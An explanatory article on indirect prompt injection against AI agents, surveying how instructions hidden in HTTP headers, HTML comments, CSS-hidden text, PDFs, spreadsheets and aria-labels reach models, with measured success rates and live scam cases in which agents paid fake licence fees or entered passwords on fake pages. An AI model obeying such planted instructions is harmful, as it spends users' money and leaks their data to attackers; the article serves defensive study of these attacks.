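# Hidden instructions to AI agents in web pages, PDFs, SVGs and images

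## How can a file say one thing to a person and another to an AI agent?

An AI agent is a language model that reads outside content and can act through tools such as a browser, an email account or a file system. When people ask an agent to compare hotels, sort invoices or screen job applications, it reads the relevant pages and files, most of which strangers wrote, and acts on what it finds. In an indirect prompt injection attack, the attacker changes what the agent does by placing instructions in content the agent will read, without altering the user's request. The part of the page or file that holds the instructions is the carrier. It may be a comment in a page's source code, a label, a metadata field such as a document's title or author, or the pixels of an image.

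An attacker can leave an instruction visible, but hiding it keeps people from noticing it. Hiding it is easy because people and agents read the same file through different software. A browser, PDF reader or spreadsheet program draws the file on a screen, and the person sees this rendered view. The agent often works from an extracted view, which is the text or structure that another program pulls out of the file and gives to the model. Nothing requires the two views to match. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (Liu and Ming, 2026) traces the problem in PDFs to the PDF standard, which lets viewers and text extractors use different parts of a file and never requires their outputs to match.

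*When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (Li, 2026) describes a budget spreadsheet in which one cell stores 1,000,000 but is formatted to display figures in thousands, so Excel shows $1,000. Li ran seven extractors on such a cell, and six returned 1,000,000. The format has legitimate uses, and 7% of the 917 real spreadsheets in Li's sample had one that materially changed a displayed value. But an attacker can also use it to mislead an AI. In October 2026, Li gave a file of this kind to four chat assistants and four coding agents, ten times each. Seven of the eight used the stored figure without mentioning the mismatch in at least nine trials. This is misinformation, since the file contains no instruction, but hidden instructions exploit the same difference between what a file displays and what software extracts from it.

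### Why the model does not just ignore the instruction

Databases can avoid a similar problem by receiving a command and a customer's text separately, so that they never interpret the text as a command. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models have no equivalent. A model takes in a sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words) and predicts the next one. That sequence, called the model's context, contains the developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of a web page, and the model has no built-in way to separate commands from data.

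Developers wrap each part of the context in tags that mark it as coming from the system, the user or a tool, and they train models to give some parts more authority than others. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities (2026)* describes these tags as useful engineering but not a hard security boundary.

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to recognise which role tag enclosed a passage. They did this for several models, using identical text under every tag so that the probes could learn only the effect of the tag. When they then removed the tags from a conversation about gardening, the probe still distinguished the model's own reasoning from the rest. Writing in the style of a role had produced nearly the same internal pattern as the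 tag for that role. When style and tag conflicted, style had the stronger effect. In three of the models, text that sounded like a user but carried a tool tag still registered as user text with an average probability between 79% and 88%. A command on a web page can therefore gain some of the user's authority by sounding like the user.

Training has made models more resistant. David C's claim is about guarantees, and within that limit it seems right. A defence that depends on the model's judgement about a text will sometimes fail, because the text may be written to influence that judgement.

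### From the price list to the order

Suppose a firm asks its agent to find the cheapest of three suppliers of printer paper and draft an order. One supplier publishes its price list as a web page. Below the list, it has added a sentence in white text on a white background telling AI assistants to prefer this supplier. A buyer who opens the page sees only a table of prices.

The agent first downloads the page from the supplier's server. Software then identifies the file type, because web pages, PDFs and photographs need different handling. At this point, an operator can block some files with a format allowlist, which admits only listed file types. The price list is ordinary HTML, the language of web pages, so it passes.

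Next, a parser turns the raw file into a structure. For a web page, this is the DOM, the tree of elements that a browser builds from the HTML, including elements it does not display. The hidden sentence is in this tree like any other text.

The software can render the file as a picture, extract its contents, or do both. Some systems rely on render-only input, which means the model receives only a picture of the displayed file, or text read from that picture by OCR (optical character recognition). Operators may also want sandboxed rendering, which opens the file in a separate, restricted process or machine so that code in it cannot reach the user's system. Sandboxing protects the computer but does not by itself change what the model reads.

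Extraction is the dominant method for office documents because it is cheaper. Li estimates that it costs roughly a hundredth as much as rendering a document and having a vision model read the result, and the difference grows with each page. Extraction requires choosing which parts of the file to read, whether to apply display rules such as number formats, and how to turn a two-dimensional layout into a single sequence of text. That last choice can change the meaning. Li built a slide whose three text boxes visibly read "Contractor indemnifies Client", then made changes to the file that were too small to see on the slide but caused common extractors to return "Client indemnifies Contractor".

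Many extractors finish by flattening the file to plain text, which discards position, colour, visibility and origin. In the flattened price list, the supplier's sentence follows the last price. A text-oriented filter then judges the extracted text by its wording, without knowing how or whether it was displayed. *CrackedPDFs* (Thienpreecha and Subramanian, 2026) argues that a hidden instruction is often suspicious because of how it reached the model, and flattening discards the evidence of that. A filter can also flag text that isn't hidden. *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) observes that the paper itself quotes many injected prompts in full view, so a filter that looks only at wording would probably flag it, although it hides nothing. Operators can also sanitize the file by removing or rewriting parts of it before the agent reads it, which avoids having to judge intent but risks losing something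 the user needed.

The remaining text goes into the prompt, alongside the developer's instructions and the user's request. If the model follows the supplier's sentence, the agent gives the firm a draft order to the wrong company, possibly with a confident explanation of the choice.

How much of this happens depends on which view the agent uses. Besides plain text and the DOM, many agents read the accessibility tree, the structured description of an interface that browsers and phones build for screen readers. Web developers can change this tree with ARIA, HTML attributes that give assistive software the name, role and state of page elements. The views of the price list with white text compare as follows.

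| View | Prices | Hidden sentence | Sign that people cannot see the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person looking at the page | Yes | No | Not applicable |
| Plain-text extraction | Yes, as a run of words and numbers | Yes | None |
| DOM | Yes | Yes | Available to software that compares text and background colours |
| Accessibility tree | Yes | Yes | Normally none, since the tree does not usually record colour |
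| Screenshot | Yes, as pixels | No | Not applicable |

The results in the table depend on the hiding method. If the page instructed the browser not to display the sentence, the DOM would still contain it, the accessibility tree would normally omit it, and some plain-text extractors would include it while others wouldn't. A screenshot also isn't quite equivalent to a person's view, because Murray found that the OCR program Tesseract could read almost-white text on a white background that people miss.

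Something close to the price-list attack may already have happened. In SecurityWeek's *The Hidden Instructions That Can Hijack AI Agents*, the security vendor Bowbridge describes an agent that had to pick the cheapest of several supplier quotes. It recommended the most expensive one, which carried an instruction in its metadata. Bowbridge names neither the customer nor the model, and vendors benefit from such stories, so this is weak evidence of how often such attacks happen.

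### One file, several extracted views

Liu and Ming's measurements suggest that the text an AI agent gets from a PDF depends on which program extracts it. They built 25 one-page PDFs, each with a different known discrepancy between the displayed page and the underlying text, and ran them through 16 PDF programs. Every discrepancy showed up in at least one program. Ten of the programs can both display a PDF and extract its text, and in all ten the extracted text differed from the display for some files. Adobe Acrobat, the most consistent, diverged on 9 of the 25 files, and Pdfium diverged on 22.

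Liu and Ming then embedded the same discrepancies in realistic documents and sent these to seven commercial AI services through their programming interfaces (APIs). They counted a service as exposed to a discrepancy if it repeated the unseen text as document content in at least one of ten calls. Gemini 3 was exposed to the fewest discrepancies, 12 of 25, and GPT-5.4 to the most, 21 of 25. One call in ten is a low threshold, but most of the exposed cases would also have met a stricter one. In the main tests, 161 of the 169 exposed combinations of service and discrepancy succeeded in at least eight calls. None of the 1,260 control runs, which used the same visible documents without the discrepancies, produced the planted text.

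Exposure can vary between services that run nominally the same model. GPT-5.4 was exposed to 21 discrepancies through OpenAI's own API and 17 through Microsoft's Azure cloud. Gemini 3 was exposed to 12 through its API and, with short documents, to none in its web chat. Liu and Ming padded the files with harmless pages and kept the planted text on the last page. At 80 pages, the web chat still repeated none of the planted text. At 120 pages, it was exposed to 21 of the 25 discrepancies. The most likely explanation is that the service renders short documents but switches to cheaper text extraction for long ones without notifying the user.

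Companies have released newer models since those tests in the spring of 2026, so the counts are dated, but the results probably still depend on the software around the model. Three Anthropic models of very different ability, Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, were exposed to the same 15 discrepancies, as one would expect if they shared a document reader and the reader determined the result.

Office files behave similarly. Li tested ten extractors and found 31 places in Word, Excel and PowerPoint files where the output of at least one differed from what a person sees by default. In 19 of these the extractor returned hidden text, and in the other 12 it left out visible text. Most such hidden text is legitimate. For example, many extractors read speaker notes, which do not appear on the slides, and 71% of the 312 real presentations Li examined contained them. A rule that treated all hidden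 text as an attack would therefore reject most slide decks.

### What the attacker controls and what harm requires

Li, like Liu and Ming, assumes an attacker who controls only the content. The attacker can shape the file and deliver it by email, through a shared drive or on a public website, but has no control over the user's request, the model, the developer's instructions or the agent's tools. The attacker doesn't need to know which extractor the target uses, though tricks that depend on reading order work better with a good guess. In a classification by Google DeepMind researchers, reported in The Decoder's *Google DeepMind study exposes six traps*, such attacks fall under content injection, which targets the agent's perception. Other categories target its reasoning or memory.

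The attacker benefits when the person who inspects the file is not the person who relies on the agent's answer. Li gives the example of résumé screening, where applicants hide text for software that reads the file before, or instead of, a recruiter.

For an injected instruction to do harm, the text has to reach the model, the model has to follow it, and the agent needs the power to carry it out. The probabilities multiply:

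P(harm) = P(text reaches the model) × P(model follows it, given that it arrives) × P(agent can carry it out, given that the model follows it)

Studies in this field report an attack success rate, the share of trials in which the agent follows the injected instruction, but each study defines success in its own way and many hold part of the attack fixed. Liu and Ming measured whether planted false claims and false answers got through, and deliberately left open whether a model would obey a command delivered the same way. Ye and colleagues measured whether an agent obeyed when given a web page that already contained an injected command, along with a file of secrets and the means to send it away. Ordinary injected commands succeeded in 26% of attempts on the small open model gpt-oss-20b and in 0% to 2% on every other model.

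The "21 of 25" and "2%" figures measure different factors, so comparing them can't show which is the true danger. The 2% figure also deserves some suspicion, because attackers choose their wording and have no reason to settle for the average success rate. In a further 1,000 attempts, Ye and colleagues found that success rose from 2% where their probes detected the least confusion about who was speaking to 70% where they detected the most.

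The harm a hidden instruction can cause depends on what the agent is able to do. David C's rule of thumb is to imagine that the attacker can directly use every tool the agent can call, and to assume the worst outcome. An agent that can only summarise the price list might still mislead the buyer, but one that can place orders might spend the firm's money before anyone reads the summary.

### From PDF Mirage to Bing

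The difference between what people see in a file and what software reads from it was a known security problem before language models were widely used. In *PDF Mirage*, Markwood, Shen and colleagues (2017) made PDFs that looked like one document to people and another to online services. They used these to subvert the software that assigns papers to reviewers at academic conferences, defeat the plagiarism checker Turnitin, and get Bing, Yahoo! and DuckDuckGo to index documents under keywords unrelated to anything on the page. The services could have used OCR to compare the extracted text with the displayed page, but they avoided it because of its overhead. Nine years later, overhead still pushes operators towards text extraction. A search engine that misread a PDF would only index it wrongly, but an AI agent may follow instructions in the hidden text.

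Language models connected to search engines sometimes follow instructions in the text they retrieve. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the term indirect prompt injection, arguing that the line between data and instructions blurs once an application feeds outside text to a model. They described attackers who plant text where a search will find it, send it by email, or trick users into pasting it themselves. They also tested Bing Chat, which could read the page open in Microsoft's Edge browser, and found that text invisible to the user could steer it. Vice's *Hackers Can Turn Bing's AI Chatbot Into a Convincing Scammer, Researchers Say* described the demonstration, in which a prompt in zero-size type made the chatbot act as a scammer and ask users for personal information. The developer Simon Willison had linked to it by 1 March (Willison,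 2023).

In a gentler test that same month, the computer scientist Mark Riedl added a line of white text on a white background to a personal web page, asking Bing to mention that Riedl was an expert on time travel, and Bing did so. Murray credits Riedl with first identifying the threat of hidden prompts in documents, but given the date of Willison's link, the Bing Chat demonstration is at least as strong a candidate for the first.

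*The Rise of Large-Language-Model Optimization* (Schneier on Security, 2024), by Judith Donath and Bruce Schneier, reports that Bing later stopped giving this answer. It wrongly describes the trick as a manipulation of training data. Bing did not need to be trained on Riedl's page. Search assistants like Bing read the pages they find and paste the text into the prompt, as Willison explained in a passage that appears in Marginal Revolution's *The game theory of prompt injections* (2023). An attacker's edit can therefore take effect the next time an agent opens the page, without any retraining. Willison also imagined product pages with hidden instructions for assistants to favour the product in comparisons, which is essentially the price-list attack.

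## What does an agent read on a web page that visitors do not see?

White text on a white background is one of many ways to hide an instruction on a web page from visitors. A web server sends more than the browser draws. Its reply can include technical details about the delivery, programmers' notes, descriptions written for search engines, and text that a style rule keeps off the screen.

How much of the content that visitors do not see reaches the model depends on which version of the page the agent extracts. Some agents pass the model the raw response, which is everything the server sent. Others pass only the HTML, or the DOM that a browser builds from it. Many strip the HTML tags and pass only the plain text. Others pass a snapshot, an outline of the displayed page that browser-automation software builds mainly from the accessibility tree.

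Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses for instructions aimed at AI systems and recorded where each one appeared. Their counts give an idea of where people put these instructions.

### Parts of the reply that browsers never draw

The server sends HTTP headers before the page itself. These are short labelled lines that give the browser information such as the file type. A site's operator can invent new headers, which browsers ignore. Khodayari and colleagues found 7,887 instructions in headers, just over half of their total, mostly under the names X-AI and X-LLM. An agent sees these instructions only if it reads the raw response.

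The HTML also contains parts that visitors do not see. Comments are notes for the people who maintain the code. Meta tags describe the page to other software, such as messaging apps that build a preview when someone shares a link. An instruction in a meta tag can therefore reach an AI system that handles only the preview. JSON-LD blocks hold structured data for search engines, such as a product's name and price. Data attributes attach values to page elements for scripts to use, and hidden form fields hold values that the browser submits along with what the user typed.

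An agent that reads the HTML gets all of these. Tag-stripping software loses most of them, because it keeps the text between tags and discards comments and attributes. JSON-LD is text inside a script element, which some extractors keep and others remove. The accessibility tree normally omits all these carriers, but it includes ARIA labels and the alternative text of images.

Scripts can also add text after the page loads. Software that downloads the HTML without running scripts misses this text, while an agent that controls a browser finds it in the DOM. *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report from Unit 42 at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a page that stored an instruction in encoded form. A script decoded the instruction in the browser and inserted it as an invisible element.

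### Text that CSS hides

Style rules, written in a language called CSS, control how a browser draws each element. The "display" and "visibility" rules can hide an element, which normally removes it from the accessibility tree but not from the DOM. Simple text extractors don't apply CSS, so they return the hidden text along with the rest.

Other methods leave the element on the page but stop people from seeing it. An author can make text fully transparent, shrink it or its box to almost nothing, match its colour to the background, clip it away, move it beyond the edge of the screen, or put another element on top of it. The accessibility tree usually keeps such text, because it mostly ignores appearance. Deleting every hidden element would also remove useful content, because web developers clip text or move it off-screen to give screen readers extra explanation, and hide menus until a user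 opens them.

The table shows which views normally keep each carrier. The raw response contains all of them except text that scripts add later, and a screenshot normally shows none of them.

| Carrier | Injections found by Khodayari and colleagues | HTML or DOM | Plain text | Accessibility tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTTP header | 7,887 | No | No | No |
| Comment | 675 | Yes | Usually no | No |
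| Meta tag | 213 | Yes | Usually no | No |
| JSON-LD and other JSON data | 1,716 | Yes | Depends on the extractor | No |
| Data attribute | No separate count | Yes | No | No |
| Hidden form field | No separate count | Yes | No | No |
| Element removed from view by "display" or "visibility" | 281 | Yes | Often | Normally no |
| Text with low contrast | 2,397 | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| Text covered by another element | 1,860 | Yes | Yes | Usually |
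| Text outside the visible area | 1,802 | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| Very small text | 1,358 | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| Very small box | 851 | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| Clipped text | 108 | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| Fully transparent text | 20 | Yes | Yes | Usually |

The CSS counts overlap because many authors combined several methods, most often small text, low contrast and a covering element.

### How common are these instructions?

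Most of the pages came from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Khodayari and colleagues searched about half of its October 2025 collection for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, such as variations of "ignore earlier instructions". Many matches were harmless, because tutorials and news articles about prompt injection quote the same phrases. Two reviewers grouped similar matches, inspected representative pages in a browser, and checked the remaining unclear cases individually. They accepted all matches in headers, since such phrases have no ordinary use there. Of 31,206 matches, they confirmed 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages.

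About a fifth of these came from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers, which the researchers queried for suspicious phrases. This is a good way to collect examples, but it can't show how common they are. The Common Crawl sample can be used to estimate that, and in it the researchers found 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or roughly one page in 124,000. These pages belonged to 285 of the sample's 24.8 million hosts (named servers). By these numbers the practice is rare, although the paper calls it widespread.

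The true figure is certainly higher, because the search would miss subtler wording, most instructions in other languages, and anything inside an image. Common Crawl also has little content that requires a login, and a site could send Common Crawl's crawler a clean page and show the instruction only to AI agents.

The injections are also repetitive. Khodayari and colleagues sorted them into 363 templates, 54 of which account for 95% of the injections. The most common, with 3,504 injections, is an instruction to the model to drop its instructions and return random numbers. Another, an instruction to repeat a fixed phrase forever, appears on 1,018 hosts, half of all the hosts in the combined collection. The X-LLM header appears on 1,017 hosts. The near match suggests that these are largely the same servers, perhaps with a shared configuration. The number of people who wrote injections may therefore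 be much smaller than the number of hosts.

About 70% of the injections were in places that browsers never draw, such as headers, comments and structured data. The researchers loaded the pages containing the rest in a browser in January 2026 and found another 2,703 injections hidden by CSS, which brings the non-visible share to 87%. Most of the other 13% had disappeared from their pages by then, and the researchers found only 236 that a visitor could see.

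Some of the tests for invisibility were loose. The researchers counted text as hidden if its contrast with the background was below 4.5 to 1, the usual accessibility minimum for body text, but people can often read text with somewhat lower contrast. Even if several hundred of the CSS cases were legible, most injections would still be invisible, because most were in headers and structured data.

### Who writes them, and why?

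Few of the people who write these injections seem to be trying to take over someone's agent. The largest category, with 8,894 injections, is meant to disrupt AI systems, usually with requests for random numbers, repeated nonsense or extremely long output. Another 4,093 contain objections to the use of personal information or copyrighted work, and 3,096 are meant to expose bots. One job advertisement includes an instruction for AI assistants to begin an application by admitting that a bot wrote it, and a note asking human readers to ignore that instruction.

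Promotion is the aim of 1,521 injections, which are written to make AI systems recommend a product, write only positive reviews or treat the page as the authoritative source on its subject. Of these, 48 promote a job candidate. Only 13 injections in the whole collection are meant to extract secrets, such as passwords or the developer's hidden instructions. The categories overlap because one injection can have several aims.

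Khodayari and colleagues classify disruption as offensive and data protection as defensive, but the two are hard to tell apart when a site's own operator tells a scraper to return random numbers. Operators wrote most of the injections. In the Common Crawl sample, 80.6% were in the operator's own content and 17.6% were in material that others had supplied, such as job advertisements. Only 1.8% were in comments and other user posts, where an outsider could most easily attack visitors to a site they don't control.

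The researchers checked the Internet Archive for copies of the Common Crawl pages from a year earlier, and 65.8% of the pages with a copy already contained an injection.

### Do models obey more often when they read plain text?

To test whether these instructions work, Khodayari and colleagues randomly selected 100 differently worded injections, along with one page containing each. They gave each page to 13 models in four views, asked for a summary, and checked by hand whether the model had followed the injection instead. This produced 5,200 runs, 1,300 for each view.

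| View | Model followed the injection | Model failed with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Snapshot | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Raw response | 0.2% | 25.8% |

The paper attributes the difference to flattening, which converts the HTML to plain text and removes the signs that a sentence was hidden. In the HTML, a model can detect that a sentence is inside a comment or has a font size of zero, and it may discount the sentence for that reason.

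The errors make it harder to tell whether this is right. HTML and raw responses are much longer than plain text, and some were too long for a model to accept. Runs that produced no summary counted as not following the injection, which made those formats look safer. Still, errors probably don't explain the whole difference. Leaving out the failed runs raises compliance on HTML only to about 1.4%. Even if the models had followed the injection in 8% of the failed runs, the rate for the smallest models on plain text, the HTML figure would be about 2.7%.

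More seriously, the study does not report how many of the 100 injections were still present in each view. An instruction in a header can't influence a model that receives only plain text, and a snapshot normally omits elements that the browser doesn't display. The figure for snapshots may therefore be low because many instructions never reached the model. If some injections were also missing from the plain text, models obeyed the remaining ones more than the reported 3.9% of the time.

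The comparison between plain text and HTML is the most useful, because the HTML contains nearly everything in the plain text and more. Models followed hidden instructions less often when they had the HTML. This may be because markup helps them recognise hidden instructions, or because one sentence has less influence in a much longer document. Separating the two explanations would require testing plain text of the same length as the HTML, which the study did not do.

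The results also depended heavily on the model. Three small models, with at most 8 billion parameters, accounted for 50 of the 81 successful injections. On plain text they followed the injected instructions in 8.0% of runs, compared with 2.4% to 3.4% for the other groups. In views other than plain text, the medium-sized and closed-source models, including GPT-5.4, almost never followed an injection. Operators who use a small model to process pages as plain text therefore face the most risk.

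The two closed-source models pointed out the injection in their answers in 25.1% of runs, and the small models did so in 4.8%. In six runs, the model warned about the instruction but followed it anyway, for example by switching to German.

All these runs tested summarization. The models had no tools, so the experiment can't show how often an injection would make an agent buy something, send an email or delete a file. Khodayari and colleagues say other tasks could make models more or less susceptible.

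### Live attacks on agents that can act

Other searches of the web have found a similar mixture of pranks, protests and promotion. Google matched phrases in Common Crawl, sorted the matches with its Gemini model, and had people review the results. One site sent AI readers to a page that never finished loading. The few attempts to steal data or delete files looked like experiments by individual site owners, and Google saw little use of the more advanced methods that security researchers had published. Malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google did not publish the counts, so the increase may have started from a very small number.

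Unit 42 found more clearly criminal examples in Palo Alto Networks' monitoring data. One page advertised military glasses at a fake discount and contained 24 attempts to make an AI ad reviewer approve it. The page's author had labelled the hiding methods in the code. Unit 42 considers this the first reported attack of its kind, but knew of no confirmed case of such an attack fooling an ad reviewer in actual use. Other pages contained instructions for agents to donate, buy running shoes or send $5,000 through PayPal.

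The proportion of injections that are hidden depends a good deal on where researchers look. In Unit 42's data, 37.8% of injections were in visible text, while Khodayari and colleagues could confirm only 236 of their 15,387 as visible. Unit 42 worked from a security company's monitoring, and its published categories do not include HTTP headers, which supplied half of the other collection. Unit 42 also counted text in page footers as visible, although few visitors read it.

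The security company Zscaler provides the best evidence of how live attacks affect agents that take actions. Its *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes a website with fake documentation for a piece of Python software. In the page's JSON-LD, the attackers claimed that developers had to buy a $3 licence to fix an error, and they included a payment link. They repeated the instruction in off-screen text. Zscaler suggests that some agents may give structured data more weight than ordinary page text, but it did not measure this separately.

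Zscaler built an agent that could browse the web and make payments, and tested it with 26 models in a sandbox with no real money at risk. Four of them paid: two Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The agent had no spending limit and was instructed to operate independently, so this was close to a worst case for the user. The report does not give the number of attempts per model, and a model that paid once might refuse the next time.

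The scam page also displayed the demand for payment to human visitors, so an agent that worked only from screenshots would have encountered it without reading the hidden text.

Zscaler's second example was a fake version of DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Hidden text described the site as the authoritative source on DeBank and told AI systems to rank it first. None of the 26 models accepted the fake when Zscaler also supplied the official site. GPT-5.4 marked the fake as legitimate when it had other web sources but not the official address, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so when it received only the fake site.

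The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-generated incident database entry dated 3 July, states that these campaigns caused financial losses. Zscaler's report contains no evidence that a real user's agent made a payment. The scammer's cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but in larger amounts than this scam requested, and Zscaler thinks the payments may have come from earlier attacks.

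The reports of live attacks also overlap. The running-shoe page that Unit 42 described in March appears in Zscaler's list of sites linked to the fake Python documentation. Zscaler traced ten such sites to a single GitHub account, so the same attacker is behind at least some of the payment scams that different companies have reported.

### Why do optimized injections succeed so much more often?

Researchers who design injections for a particular agent report much higher success rates. In *MUZZLE*, Syros, Rose and colleagues built a system that designs such injections automatically. It first gives the agent a harmless task, such as answering questions in a software project, and records which parts of each page the agent reads. It then ranks the places where an ordinary user could post text, puts a placeholder in the most promising one, and runs the agent again. When the placeholder comes into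 view, the system saves exactly what the model receives.

A language model uses that text as a test case, writing and revising instructions until one diverts the target model. The system then posts the instruction and runs the complete agent. If the attack fails, the system rewrites the instruction or tries a different place on the page.

The researchers tested this on copies of a code-hosting site, a forum, a classified-advertising site and a database tool in a closed environment. They report 44 successful attacks across the 100 runs in their tables, and several of these attacks share the same goal. Agents deleted accounts, posted scam links and removed other users' advertisements. In one scenario, an agent entered the user's password on a fake login page disguised as a verification step. This attack worked in four of five runs with GPT-4o.

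An agent called Browser Use, running GPT-4o, began to pursue the attacker's goal in 43 of 55 runs but completed it in only 18. It often returned to the user's task, especially before an irreversible action such as a deletion. GPT-4.1 was more likely to keep pursuing the attacker's goal once it had started.

The agent's design also mattered. Agent-E, which separates planning from browsing, completed the attacker's goal in 7 of 15 runs on the code-hosting site, compared with 3 of 15 for Browser Use. Syros and colleagues attribute this to Agent-E's planner, which receives only a report of whether each step succeeded and so cannot detect that the browsing component is doing something else.

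Syros and colleagues then compared MUZZLE's injections with those of WASP, an earlier benchmark that uses fixed, hand-written text. Over ten runs on each of three sites, MUZZLE's injections succeeded 86.7% of the time and WASP's 20%. The comparison favours MUZZLE because the researchers chose goals that it had already achieved at least once. The 86.7% is a good estimate of how reliably a successful injection works again, but not of how often a new search would find one.

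The difference between 86.7% and the 3.9% from the summarization runs cannot be attributed to optimization alone, because the two experiments differ in several other ways. MUZZLE put instructions where the agent was known to read them, whereas many of the instructions that Khodayari and colleagues collected may never have reached the model. The target models also differed. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were already old when Syros and colleagues published their results, and none of the agents had dedicated defences against prompt injection.

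Wording probably accounts for much of the remaining difference. About 99% of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found openly tell the model to abandon its task. Developers have trained newer models to resist known attacks, and these phrases are among the best known. *Mind the Web* (Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) instead presents malicious instructions as help with the user's task. It reports success rates of 80% to 100% for nine types of attack on four web agents, including OpenAI's Operator. The fake Python documentation used a similar approach, since a developer trying to fix an error might well have to buy a licence.

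The agent's task can make such wording more or less convincing. A request for random numbers is out of place in a summarization task. An agent completing a purchase or repairing code normally follows directions from the pages it visits, so an extra step stands out less. Summarization tests may therefore understate the risk to agents that take actions, although no study here gave the same injections to the same models with and without tools.

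Attackers on the web have also had less reason to test their work. A site owner who objects to AI scrapers can add a sentence to a header and never check whether it works. A thief has more reason to keep revising, and MUZZLE shows that software can automate most of the revision. A representative successful run took about 15 minutes.

MUZZLE's most effective injections were in ordinary comments and replies, which people could also read. Hiding an instruction makes visitors and moderators less likely to notice and remove it, but a visible instruction can also divert an agent if it is well written.

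## How do accessibility labels carry instructions?

Screen readers, the programs that read an interface aloud to blind people, need text for everything on a page. A button that shows only a picture of a shopping basket has no text, so web developers attach a label to it. Sighted visitors usually don't see the label, but many agents read it. An attacker who controls part of a page's code can therefore put an instruction in the label without changing how the page looks.

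### How a browser names a button

A browser builds the accessibility tree from the DOM. Each object in the tree has a role, such as button or text box, and may have states, such as ticked or disabled. Most also have a name. W3C's *Accessible Name and Description Computation 1.2* (2026), a draft from the organisation that sets web standards, specifies how browsers work out that name. Somewhat simplified, the browser goes down this list and uses the first source that supplies any text:

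1. Other elements that the developer has designated as the label, using an attribute called aria-labelledby
2. The element's own aria-label attribute
3. A label built into HTML, such as an image's alternative text
4. The text inside the element
5. A tooltip

In the accessibility tree, an aria-label replaces the text inside a button, which is usually the text visitors see. A button could therefore display "Cancel" but have the name "Confirm" in the tree. Honest developers use aria-labels to make pages clearer. For example, a news site with twenty "Read more" links can label each one with its article's title.

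An element's accessible name is a plain string, so an agent that receives "Confirm" can't tell whether the word came from visible text or from an attribute. Elements can also have a description, a longer explanation that comes from separate attributes and may be just as invisible.

The accessibility tree omits elements that CSS removes from view but keeps those that are transparent, off the screen or covered. These unseen elements can even supply the names of visible objects. Developers can also use the aria-hidden attribute to remove an element from the tree while leaving it on the screen, so an agent that reads only the tree could miss a warning that sighted visitors see.

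Hidden text that another element references is an exception. If a visible form field uses a hidden element as its label, the browser includes the hidden text in the field's accessible name. Igalia's *Accessible name computation in Chromium chapter III* (2023), by a developer who maintains this part of Chrome's code, describes how browsers handled the details differently. In its example, a field takes its name from a hidden element containing four pieces of text, some of them also hidden individually. Safari's engine returned "d", Chrome "bcd" and Firefox "abcd".

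The standard now includes everything inside the referenced element, partly because browsers discard early in processing the information about which parts the developer hid individually. An agent's developer therefore can't rely on removing hidden elements from the tree, because their text may already be part of a visible element's name.

### Why agents read the tree

The accessibility tree is much shorter than the HTML. *Read More, Think More* (Enomoto, Obara and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 330 office tasks, such as filling in forms and ordering equipment. With GPT-5.1, the average input per step was 6,720 tokens for the tree and 56,653 for the HTML. Adding a screenshot to the tree raised the average to only 7,446.

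The tree also lists the things an agent can click or type into, each with a role and a name. Agent software usually adds an identifier to each entry. The model returns an action and an identifier, and the software performs the action on the matching element. Chrome for Developers' *A developer toolkit to make your website agent-ready* describes the tree as the primary data model for agents.

Few agent developers rely on the accessibility tree alone. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) points out that many sites don't fully meet accessibility guidelines, which leaves gaps in the tree. Google's guide for web developers, *Build agent-friendly websites* (Kulikowski and More), describes agents that check a list of elements from the DOM and the tree against a screenshot.

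The accessibility tree is shorter than the HTML, but which input works better depends on the model. In Enomoto and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.1 with extended reasoning completed 55.8% of tasks with the tree and 73.3% with the HTML, which included layout information such as which element was on top of another. The small open model gpt-oss-20b completed 46.4% with the tree and 27.6% with the HTML, where it more often tried to use elements that did not exist. Operators of small models thus have reason to choose the tree for both cost and accuracy. Small models also followed injected instructions most often in Khodayari and colleagues' summarization tests.

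### Early attacks through labels

*EIA* (Liao, Mo and colleagues, 2024), short for "environmental injection attack", describes using aria-labels to steal personal information. The attacker is assumed to be able to alter the site's code, either as a dishonest developer or through a compromised software library. The attacker adds a transparent copy of a form field, with an aria-label that marks it as the right place to enter, say, the recipient's name. If the agent types the name there, a script sends it to the attacker and deletes the field. The agent then continues with the user's task, so nothing seems to have gone wrong.

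The researchers tested this on 177 steps from tasks on real websites, using saved copies of the pages and an agent called SeeAct. With GPT-4V, the attack succeeded in up to 70% of steps when the copied field was just above the real one. Success varied considerably with position, and the average across eight positions was 38%. The researchers also tried adding a separate form, and an instruction in an aria-label worked about as well as one in ordinary text, with averages of 44% and 45%.

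SeeAct chose its next step from a screenshot and used the HTML only to find the right element, so its planning stage never received the transparent text. As a result, Liao and colleagues failed every time they tried to make the agent reveal the user's entire request. When they made the text faintly visible, at 20% opacity, the attack succeeded in up to 16% of steps. SeeAct did not use the accessibility tree, but under W3C's rules transparent fields would have appeared there too.

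Zhang, Yu and Yang (2025), in *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups*, later measured the effect of a label separately from the effect of what is on the screen. They showed agents a pop-up with an instruction to click it, and repeated the instruction in the pop-up's text label. The agents received both a screenshot and the accessibility tree. With GPT-4 Turbo on desktop tasks, agents clicked the pop-up in 91.8% of the steps where it appeared, compared with 68.1% when the label was empty. With GPT-4o on web tasks, emptying the label reduced the figure from 62.1% to 42.9%. The visible pop-up accounted for most of the clicks, but the label added roughly 20 percentage points in both tests.

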